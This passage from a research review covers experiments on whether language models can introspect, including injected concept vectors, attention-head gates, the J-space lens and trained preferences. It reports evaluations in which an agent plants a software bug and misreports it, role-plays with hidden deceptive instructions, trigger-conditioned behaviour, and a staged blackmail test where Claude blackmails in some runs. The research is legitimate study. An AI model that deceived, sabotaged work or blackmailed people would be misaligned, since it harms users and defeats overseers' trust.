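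To find out which part of post-training does this, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released copies from several stages of its training. After the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, it claimed to detect a thought 11.5 percentage points less often with an injection than without one. The next stage, direct preference optimization, shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. After that stage, the model claimed to detect a thought 9.8 points more often with an injection than without one.

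The researchers then retrained the copy from the first stage on 5,000 of these pairs in several ways. The table gives the rate of claimed detections with an injection minus the rate without one.

| Training on the 5,000 pairs | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Prefer the better answer | +14.4 |
| Swap better and worse at random | +0.6 |
| Imitate the better answers only | −13.5 |
| Prefer the worse answer | −21.8 |

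The contrast between good and bad answers seems to matter more than their subject. Pairs from mathematics alone gave a difference of 7.8 points, and multilingual pairs alone gave 14.9. So the model can acquire this ability without training that mentions injected thoughts, but Macar and colleagues don't know how the training produces it. They also couldn't reproduce most of the effect in Gemma. When they applied their own preference training to the early version, the difference was 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished model.

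Post-training also appears to reduce detection. It teaches assistants to refuse harmful requests and often to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, detection of a weaker injection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The gates still worked in this version of the model.

In another experiment, they trained a single vector and added it to the activations on every trial. The detection rate for concepts that were not in the training examples rose by 74.7 points, with no false alarms, and they concluded that the model had more introspective ability than it normally shows. The rate of correctly naming the concept, which they measured by supplying the opening of the reply, rose by only 21.9 points. With the same vector, Gemma detected text that someone else had inserted into its replies 16.1%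 of the time, down from 36.3%. The vector seems to have made the model more willing to make confident claims about itself, which helps on a test where it had often not made a claim that would have been correct.

### A gate and a router

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked a model where they had made a change, rather than what it was thinking about. They showed the model ten labelled words and injected a concept vector at one of them, or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own earlier words as a clue.

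The researchers tested Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the models chose the right word on 54%, 44% and 66% of trials with an injection. Guessing at random among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. The models' scores are for concepts that the researchers had selected because the models located them well. Llama also named a word on 37% of trials without an injection, so its answers are much less trustworthy than the other two models'.

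The circuit the researchers found consists of attention heads, which are the individual attention operations within a layer. In the middle layers, 32 heads act as a gate, influencing whether the model reports a change at all. In a later layer, one or two heads act as a router, influencing which word it reports. The researchers disabled either group by replacing its heads' outputs with the ones they produce when there is no injection. The table shows how often each model then answered "none" despite an injection.

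| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing disabled | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Router disabled | 49.3% | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Gate disabled | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Both disabled | 83.4% | 61.4% | 79.4% |

Disabling the gate made the models deny most injections. Disabling the router had a smaller effect on denials but made the models less accurate about which word had changed.

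To see what the router does, Zou and colleagues forced it to attend to the position of a different word. Qwen then named that word on 63% of trials and the correct one on 2%. For Llama the figures were 70% and 4%. The effect was weaker in Gemma, which named the wrong word on 36% of trials and the correct one on 28%.

In a run without an injection, the researchers also gave the gate heads their outputs from a run with an injection at one word, and the router heads their outputs from a run with an injection at a different word. The models named the router's word on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's word on 3% to 5%. So the gate heads can lead a model to report a change without determining which word it names.

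These gates differ from those in the larger Gemma model, which are features in the feedforward parts. Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered much in that model. The tasks may explain the difference. Macar and colleagues injected the concept both earlier and at the position where the answer begins, whereas Zou and colleagues injected it only at one earlier word, so attention had to bring the information forward. Zou and colleagues also didn't study what the feedforward parts do.

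### Where the thought is, but not what it is about

Zou and colleagues argue that their models do more than translate a change into a label. When they disabled the gate but supplied the router with its outputs from an injection, the models still usually answered "none", so information about the location was not enough to produce a report. They take this as indirect evidence that the models meet Lindsey's requirement that a model represent its own state before reporting it. But the result shows only that the report depends on two conditions, which could also be true of a system that doesn't represent its own state.

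They also argue that the models respond to what the experimenters injected and not merely to something being unusual. With random vectors of the same size, Qwen chose the right word on only 0.8% of trials, Llama on 6.7% and Gemma on none. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they had selected the concepts for success but not the random vectors. In a sample of concepts that Qwen located badly, it chose the right word on only 1.7% of trials, hardly better than with random vectors. Llama and Gemma did better with their own badly located concepts, choosing correctly on 21% and 18% of trials, so something about real concepts does seem to help those two models.

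A concept's content can thus affect whether the model reports it. Concepts that the model located well changed the keys read by the gate heads only 8% to 22% more than badly located ones did, but those changes matched the heads' queries 20% to 80% more strongly. The content still doesn't appear in the answer. If the affected word is number 6, the correct answer is "6" whether the experimenter injected *volcanoes* or *oceans*.

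The report is therefore a separate description that picks out the injected state only by its position. Redirecting the router makes the model report the state at the wrong word, an error that couldn't occur if the report contained the state. The router normally attends to the token immediately after the affected word, not to the word itself, so it must be reading some effect that earlier layers have left there.

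Nobody asked these models what the injected thought was about, so the experiment can't show whether the router could also carry content. An experimenter could inject *volcanoes* at word 3 and *bread* at word 7, ask what the thought at word 3 was about, and then redirect the router to word 7. If the answer changed from "volcanoes" to "bread", the heads that locate a state would also help select the content of the report. If the answer stayed the same while the reported location changed, the model would be using different mechanisms to locate the state and to name it.

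## Testing whether the representations a model can report are the ones it reasons with

If a report reuses the state it describes, changing that state should change both the report and the model's reasoning. In the story about Anna's keys, for example, swapping that state for another should change both what the model says it is representing and where it says Anna should look. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used the same kind of intervention to test both reports and reasoning, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

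### Finding what a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues first had to find the representations a model could put into words if the occasion arose. They built a tool for this, the Jacobian lens, which estimates an activation's average effect on the words the model may produce from then on.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry records how much one number in a top-layer vector changes when one number in a lower-layer vector changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues computed these tables over 1,000 prompts and averaged them into one table for each layer,

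J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(top, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

where the average covers the prompts, the positions t, and every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation, they apply the table and then the network's usual final step,

scores(ℓ) = W · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ, t)).

The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model say. (Leaving out J(ℓ) gives the logit lens.) They took an average because an activation might make a word more likely only in one unusual context, and they wanted the words it makes more likely in general.

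For example, Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the lens finds it in the middle layers.

Each token has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than there are numbers in an activation, so unrestricted sums of them could probably produce any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space using only sparse combinations, which are sums of the form

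c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with no c below zero,

where the v's are J-lens vectors and k is small, usually no more than 25. The sum closest to a given activation is its J-space component, and whatever is left over lies outside the J-space. In Sonnet 4.5 the J-space holds meaningful content from a little over a third of the way up the network until just before the top. It typically has about 25 vectors active at once, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

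### One exchange, two kinds of question

To exchange one concept for another, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of an activation lies along each of the two J-lens vectors, switch the two amounts, and leave the rest alone. If V holds the two vectors and c the two amounts, the new activation is

h + V(c′ − c),

where c′ is c in reverse order.

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when they replaced it with "Rugby", the model named rugby. In the web-spinning example, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step like this, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept on 70% of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

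The spider's vector might already partly encode the answer "8", so exchanging it could change the model's answer without any reasoning. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the vectors for the answers themselves. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier, which suggests that the model works out the animal before the number of legs.

The closest comparison between reporting and reasoning used eight passages whose language was clear but never stated. With a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the model's representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" while it processed the words of the question. Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued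 the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They made concept vectors without using the lens, split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside, and used each part for the exchanges. The table gives the success rates. An exchange counted as successful for reports if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and for reasoning if the new answer was the most likely one.

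| What the researchers exchanged | Report | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vectors' variation in the report experiment and roughly 10–15% in the reasoning experiment, but it produced most of the effect in both.

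The researchers also repeated the injection experiment with J-lens vectors, adding one only while the model read the user's message. They wrote the opening of the model's reply, which claimed that it had detected a thought. With *lightning* injected, the model named lightning only at the point where the reply called for it. The model named the injected concept on 54% of trials. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best carry J-space content between positions cut that rate to 9%, while disabling randomly chosen heads didn't lower it. This is good evidence for carry-over from the message to the reply, although the researchers again supplied the self-ascription. Without an injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", which also appeared in the lens readout at a comma in the question. So at least one default answer of this kind may come from a state that was already active while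 the model read the prompt.

### Suppressing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to produce, so as to disrupt its reasoning and not just its output.

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Sonnet 4.5 also became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. It remained about as good as before at classifying the sentiment of a text, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. It solved school mathematics problems much better when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps replaced what the J-space would have held.

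A milder version of the suppression changed how models described their own experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, but its language was flatter and more mechanical. Its language changed in the same way when it described someone else opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The J-space therefore seems to supply content for descriptions of experience, whether or not the model ascribes the experience to itself.

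### Training an answer that nobody asks for

If a model reasons with the representations it would use in a report, training it to give different reports should change how it acts even when it isn't asked for a report. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training.

1. They had Haiku 4.5 begin 10,000 tasks and cut each transcript off at a random turn.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
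3. They gave the model 20 principles from the document Anthropic uses to describe how Claude should behave, and had it write an answer based on the relevant ones.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the answer from the transcript and the question alone. The training adjusted the model only for what it wrote in the answer, not for how it did the task.

They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, it received 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one, and had to write a short progress report. In the other, 100 role-plays gave it a job with a hidden deceptive instruction, such as overstating legal risks to increase a client's bill. A grading model scored the responses from 0 for open disclosure to 1 for full deception.

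After training, the lens showed more words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" in the activations before the model answered. The researchers removed the vectors for these words, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second, and retested both versions of the model.

| Average dishonesty score | Planted bug | Role-plays |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
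| Untrained model, vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model, vectors removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Removing the vectors undid nearly all of the improvement on the planted-bug test but only part of it on the role-plays, where the untrained model also became more deceptive without them. With the vectors removed from both models, the trained model was still better by 0.25, compared with 0.33 before the removal. Most of the training's effect on the role-plays therefore seems to depend on something other than these vectors.

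Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, found the technique "very cool" but "not much evidence" for the paper's main claims, since various theories of how language models work could have motivated it. His comments appear with those of other invited researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). His doubt seems right about the change in behaviour, because training a model on thousands of essays on honesty might make it more honest in general, just as a person who writes such essays may become more honest without using any particular thought from them. Removing the vectors is more informative, because it connects the improvement on the planted-bug test to representations of words the model had learned to say.

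### Editing from the side of the report

These experiments are the strongest evidence so far that models reason with the same representations they report. When a model names an injected concept, the vector may only have made that word a more likely output. But making the word "ant" more likely doesn't explain why a model would answer "6", the number of legs an ant has.

The exchanges are also evidence that the representations a model can report aren't just a separate description of its reasoning. In the spider example, the exchange changed the reasoning, which editing a separate description would not have done.

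Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, similarly raises the possibility that the J-space is like a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. It treats the change from soccer to rugby as ruling this out. But if someone alters a scoreboard, a spectator reading it will report the altered score even though the game hasn't changed. To rule out this possibility, we have to show that altering the J-space also changes the model's reasoning, as the spider example does.

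This is also why the results on reports are less impressive than they look. The lens selects vectors for their effect on words, so we would expect swapping them to change what a model says. The only discovery is that these vectors also play a part in the model's reasoning.

Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, in the same collection of commentaries, extend this worry to the finding that J-lens vectors influence much of the network. We should expect a method that looks for vectors with large effects on later output to find influential ones, even if each works differently. They accept that models have representations that can be both reported and used in reasoning, but doubt that the experiments show that a single system underlies them. This doubt matters less for reuse, which could be true of one concept at a time. Their point also doesn't explain why exchanging "France" for "China" leads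 the model to answer *Beijing* when asked about the capital and *Asia* when asked about the continent. But such exchanges are less reliable than this example suggests. The right answer ranked first on only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange.

### A mixed replication

Nanda and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, after Anthropic sent them a draft. Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on the model's reports. They had moderate success detecting concepts they had told the model to think about while it copied a text, and they reproduced an experiment in which the model works in one language while the lens finds words in another.

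They had less success with the experiments on reasoning. The rhyme-planning and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda says could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. For two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer worked better throughout.

Nanda explains how this could happen without two steps of reasoning. Suppose a question asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The network might represent "Paris" roughly as general Frenchness plus a marker for capital cities. Swapping the French part for another country's would then change the capital directly. The timing of the effects in Claude counts against this explanation for Claude, but the Qwen results don't rule it out for that model.

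Nanda still believes that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read, and he says his team replicated the paper's core claims. But the failures matter for the question of reuse, because they were concentrated in the experiments on reasoning, where the setup did not guarantee success.

Nanda is also cautious about experiments in which a model writes at length. In one, Gurnee and colleagues removed vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 faced a staged opportunity for blackmail. The model then said that the situation was a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. The report and the behaviour changed together, as reuse predicts. But removing the vectors may only have stopped the model from writing that the situation was a test, and that omission could then have changed its behaviour. Nanda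 suspects that removing them also had some real effect, since the original model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test.

### The same vector or the same occurrence

Containment requires the report to include the same occurrence of the representation that the model reasons with, not just the same vector. Most of the exchanges can't show that it does.

Gurnee and colleagues usually made an exchange at many positions and over a range of layers. If the network had separate representations of France for answering geography questions and for reports, but encoded both with the same vector, the exchange would have altered both, just as replacing a name throughout a company's files changes both the invoice and the delivery note. Anthropic argues that the answers must all draw on one shared representation, because if there were several copies, the exchange would have changed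 at most one answer. That follows only if the copies used different vectors or the edit reached only one place.

The researchers also asked for the language of the passage and for the famous author in separate runs. So the results support redeployment, in which the network uses the same concept for reasoning and for reporting, more clearly than containment. The *lightning* injection comes closer to tracking a single occurrence, because the researchers added the vector while the model read the question, and attention carried it into the answer. But in that experiment the model only had to name the concept, not reason with it.

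Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes another experiment, which indicates that two uses of a concept can depend on different layers. The two authors are neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory of consciousness, according to which information becomes conscious when a shared system makes it available to many specialised processes in the brain. They discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress, and some of their suggestions led to new experiments.

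In one experiment, a passage mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The researchers asked Claude either to name the country the passage implied or to name a different one. Removing the vector for *France* from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked to, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. Removing the vector from later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. Claude therefore seems to need an earlier representation of France to avoid the word and a later one to say it.

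### What the model uses without reporting it

Most of a model's processing takes place outside the J-space, and there the evidence sometimes suggests that the model reports with different representations from the ones it reasons with. For example, Claude has to track how many characters it has used to break lines at a regular width. When Gurnee and colleagues had it continue a passage, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for ones in the sixties didn't move the line break. When they asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. It also changed Claude's answer about the number's first letter from F to S.

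The number the model reports can therefore be wrong while the count that guides its line breaks is right. Similarly, a typist may feel when a line is nearly full but have to count the characters to say how many there are. Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-space as encoding such information again in a verbal form, rather than pointing to the original representation. On this account, the model uses the reported number to work out that number's first letter, but uses the original count to break the line.

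The questions about line length and the language of the passage also aren't really about the model, because it can answer both by considering the text alone. The experiments on Spanish therefore show that a model uses the same representations to reason and to report on a passage, rather than on itself. The question about a sport is about what the model was thinking of, but the model doesn't have to use the sport it chose in any reasoning.

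Dehaene and Naccache hold that a conscious machine would need both to make information available throughout the system and to monitor itself. They think the J-space meets the first requirement and shows preliminary signs of the second. A model could meet the first, and so reason with what it can report, without ascribing any state to itself.

### From a list of words to a thought

The lens finds single tokens, so "prompt injection", a kind of attack hidden in text, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a person reading the list has to put them together. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates these concepts, and that the model may organise them in ways the lens can't detect.

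For the story about Anna, a list might contain "keys", "drawer", "coat", "Anna" and "Ben". It would be the same whether the model represented Anna's keys as in the drawer and Ben's as in the coat, or the other way round. Butlin and his co-authors suggest that a model may have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on, which a vector for the word "dog" would miss. So replacing France with China may change part of a thought, but you can't tell from the list what the whole thought was.

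The same limit applies to the attitude, although some readings contain words that suggest one. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens readings included "orange", "thinking" and "imagine". When they told it not to think about something, "damn" appeared on 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the version without post-training. The word never appeared when they told either version to think about the concept. They tentatively interpret "damn" as a sign that the model registers its own failure, but they haven't shown that the failure causes the word to appear, rather than the instruction itself.

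"Thinking" and "orange" together also don't amount to the judgment "I am thinking of an orange", because they fit equally well with the model representing that the user wants someone to think of one. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the J-space contains representations of the model's own representations or only first-order states that are easier to report. If it contains only first-order states, the lens has found only content that could be part of a self-ascription.

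## Training in a preference and checking whether choice and report share a source

To test whether a report draws on the state it describes, researchers can also train a new preference into a model and then ask the model what it prefers. They chose the preference, so they know the right answer, and the training examples never state it.

Jan Betley and colleagues introduced this method in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). In one experiment, they trained models to gamble, for example by taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain one. The models described themselves as risk-seeking. A model trained to write code with security holes described its code as insecure. Other models learned a game where they had to get a person to say a certain word, such as "ring", without saying it themselves.

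These models couldn't have copied their self-descriptions from the training examples, which contained only the behaviour. But causal bypassing could also explain why the self-descriptions were accurate, and Betley and colleagues did not rule this out.

### One vector behind the choices and the description

Most follow-up work uses low-rank adapters, a cheap way of training a large model further. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small addition to them. If W is one of the network's matrices, with d rows and k columns, and x is its input, the adapted layer computes

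h = (W + (α/r) BA) x,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the strength. For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000, an adapter of rank r = 8 has 80,000 numbers to train instead of 25 million. At rank 1, Ax is a single number, so the adapter can only add more or less of one fixed vector, B.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied what such an adapter adds after training on risky or safe choices. They recorded its additions at one layer over 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along the same line, so the adapter added much the same vector to both texts. When they trained a model to choose safely and read the vector with the logit lens, the ten highest-scoring words included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce"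 in several languages, but also "clarinet". They suggest that the network already had a representation of risk or safety that it used for many purposes, and that training caused the adapter to activate it.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended this to the insecure code and the word game in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. With only a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, models described their new risk preference in 100% of answers and their insecure code in 85%. In the word game, the rate was 66% for one secret word and 56% for another. Replacing the adapter with a single vector, trained on the same examples and added to the activations, worked as well or slightly better.

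There doesn't seem to be a general vector for self-knowledge. The vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and adding a risk vector made a model describe its code as insecure in only about 20% of answers.

These results make it very plausible that the behaviour and the description share a source, but they don't show that the model consults its preference to describe it. A vector that represents something like *risk* could make the model more likely to choose gambles and also more likely to answer "risk" to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Similarly, a few drinks may make a man reckless and also make him boast of being reckless, and his boast would be true even if he hadn't noticed anything about himself.

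Wang and colleagues also trained models to gamble only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The models learned this behaviour, and even adding a single vector at a fixed position reproduced it, but the trained models were worse than the original at reporting whether they had a trigger. In earlier work, Betley and colleagues had more success with reports of this kind.

### Random weights for a hundred characters

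In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models preferences that are much harder to guess than a preference for risk, which can be summed up in a word. They invented 100 choosers, most of them named after fictional characters, and gave each one a type of purchase, such as condos for Macbeth. Each chooser weighed five features of the options, using random weights between −100 and 100. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per chooser without showing them the weights.

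Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a follow-up with the same design, give an example in which Prometheus chooses between two hotels. An option's score is

U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where pᵢ is the weight on feature i, xᵢ is the option's value for that feature, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range. The table below uses their two hotels with made-up weights and ranges. Each contribution is the weight times the difference between the hotels, as a share of the range.

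| Feature | Hotel A | Hotel B | Range | (A − B) / range | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles to city centre | 2.8 | 4.9 | 0 to 10 | −0.21 | −50 | +10.5 |
| Room size, square feet | 458 | 428 | 200 to 600 | +0.075 | 100 | +7.5 |
| Guest rating | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1 to 5 | +0.225 | −80 | −18.0 |
| Noise, decibels | 37 | 46 | 20 to 70 | −0.18 | 60 | −10.8 |
| Age in years | 0 | 2 | 0 to 50 | −0.04 | 20 | −0.8 |

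The contributions add up to −11.6, so Prometheus prefers hotel B. Almost anyone else would choose A, which is closer, larger, better rated, quieter and newer. A model can't predict Prometheus's choices from what people usually want.

After training, the researchers estimate the weights the model actually uses. They give it new pairs of options and fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights b that best predict its choices by the rule

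P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ bᵢdᵢ)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the options on feature i, as a share of the range. In separate conversations, they ask the model to imagine the same kind of choice and to state only how heavily it weighted each feature. The model therefore can't work out the weights from choices it has just made.

Suppose the regression gives weights of −40, 100, −70, 50 and 10 for Prometheus. A report of −30, 80, −60, 70 and 20 would correlate with these at 0.98. A sensible traveller's answer, such as −60, 50, 90, −70 and −30, would correlate at −0.13. Correlation doesn't penalize errors of scale, so a report with every weight halved would score the same.

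Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested the models on characters with no trained preferences. For these, the models relied on their own ideas of what a character such as Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The table gives the correlations.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in choices and target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
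| Reported weights and weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original model's reports and weights the trained model used | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported weights and weights used, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' reports hardly correlated with the new weights, so common sense can't explain the trained models' success. A single constant vector can't either, because the models learned 500 different weights and had to produce the right five for each character. The improvement on untrained preferences is also impressive, because the models hadn't simply learned more answers.

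Plunkett and colleagues say that they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Learning to choose as Prometheus might also have taught a model to answer correctly about Prometheus. Singh and colleagues add that the model might retrieve a stored fact about its preferences without monitoring any decision. They also note that an outsider who collected many of the model's choices could estimate the weights, as the experimenters did.

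The reports are also about characters. A model's report of how much weight Prometheus gives to noise describes a preference that guides the model's own choices, but only while it plays Prometheus. Similarly, a novelist can accurately say what her detective would order for lunch without describing her own tastes.

### Choosing well and reporting badly

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models, which let them follow the training and look inside the network. They trained adapters on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Before this training, the four larger models described their choices better than chance, presumably because common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. Training replaced those preferences with random ones, and the reports became less accurate. All five models learned to choose according to the new preferences, but only the largest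 began to report accurately again.

They then trained the 32-billion-parameter model with slightly different settings, saving copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The table gives correlations averaged over the 100 characters.

| | Choices and target weights | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model's choices had nearly stopped improving long before it could describe how it made them. Its descriptions later became accurate even though it was never trained on self-reports.

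At the early checkpoint, the model had preferences that reliably guided its choices, but it misdescribed most of them, perhaps because its reports still followed common sense. That can't explain the results for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, whose reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. Common sense has no systematic relation to random weights, so reports based on it should have had a correlation near zero. The negative correlation suggests that the reports depended on the new preferences but tended to reverse them, so that a model that chose noisy hotels for a character would tend to say the character disliked noise. Atkinson and colleagues don't explain the effect. If it is real, a learned preference can cause reports that systematically misdescribe it.

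The delay did not appear in Gemma 4 models, whose reports either became accurate along with the choices or stayed inaccurate. Qwen's reports also collapsed much less when the researchers let the same checkpoints reason in writing before answering, though they tried this on only one training run.

### Moving the preference to earlier layers

To find out what had changed between the two checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from successive groups of the network's 64 layers, starting from either end. As they removed it from more layers, the choices and the reports stopped following the target weights. This happened five or six layers lower at the later checkpoint, so the information about preferences had apparently moved to lower layers.

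They suspect that the model already had a way to put such information into words, and that this mechanism could use the preferences only once they were available early enough. This fits how a transformer works, since earlier layers can't use what later layers compute unless the model writes it down. That might also explain why written reasoning helps.

If this is right, forcing the preferences into early layers should improve the reports. The researchers tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, whose reports are inaccurate when all 40 layers are trained. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became markedly more accurate, and the model's choices still correlated with the targets at 0.75 or higher. To check whether the improvement came simply from training fewer parameters, they also trained only the later layers. The correlation between reports and choices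 was then about zero or negative.

This is good evidence that the location of a preference affects whether the model can report it, though the researchers don't know why training moves it in the larger model.

### Comparing the parts used for choosing and for reporting

Atkinson and colleagues next asked whether accurate reporters use the same parts of the adapter to choose and to report. They kept the early and late checkpoints fixed and, for each new character, trained a small extra adapter on each checkpoint. They then kept only the characters for whom both models chose well but the reports differed sharply, which left 32 pairs of models. In each pair, the model built on the early checkpoint reported inaccurately and the one built on the late checkpoint reported accurately.

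Activation patching, in which an experimenter replaces activations and observes the effect, would show how much each part of the adapter matters, but doing this separately for every part is slow. Attribution patching estimates the effects from slopes instead. The researchers turned up the whole extra adapter in K = 7 steps and computed, for each part s,

a(s) = Σₜ (1/K) Σₖ δₖ(s, t) · gₖ(s, t),

where δₖ(s, t) is what that part adds at position t in step k. L measures how far the model's predictions still are from those with the adapter fully on, and gₖ(s, t) is the slope of L with respect to that addition. The most important parts have the most negative scores, because they do the most to reduce L.

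Each model has one list of scores for choosing and another for reporting. The cosine similarity between the lists is the model's attribution similarity, which is 1 if both tasks depend on the parts in the same proportions and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in accurate reporters, but it depended most on layer 49 in inaccurate ones.

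The scores are only estimates, so the researchers checked them by intervening. They ranked the adapter's matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the full adapter's effect this restored on the other task. For example, they might test whether the matrices most important for choosing hotels were enough to change the reports. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than inaccurate ones to restore the same share of the effect. Even matrices chosen at random restored more of the effect in accurate reporters.

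The method doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so it could in principle apply to a report in an unknown language or about something nobody can check. But Atkinson and colleagues warn that they studied only adapters with simple preferences they had built themselves. The method also distinguishes groups better than individual models. The two groups' scores overlap, and a low score is not strong evidence that a report is inaccurate.

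The difference in similarity between the pairs could also come from some other effect of 2,000 more training steps, because every accurate reporter was built on the late checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the early checkpoint. To avoid this problem, the researchers compared characters within the early checkpoint, where the model reported some characters' preferences much better than others'. Attribution similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375. The researchers call this a sign of life and not a finding that can stand alone.

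Some models that reported accurately had low similarity, and the researchers suggest that such a model could be a "correct confabulator", which describes itself accurately without drawing on the process it describes. It might, for instance, store "Prometheus likes noise" somewhere that plays no part in choosing hotels. The model would then have two records of the preference, but nobody could tell this from its answers as long as the training examples were consistent with both. If someone then changed only the record it used for choosing, its reports would become false.

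### Training a model to explain itself

Other researchers train models directly on correct descriptions of themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about a network's internal workings, using answers from existing interpretability methods. In one task, they replaced a word in the model's input with a vector and trained the model to say what kind of text activates it. If a vector is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right answer is something like "city names". In another task, the model predicted how an output would change if someone swapped in activations from a different prompt, such as one about Rome in place of one about Paris.

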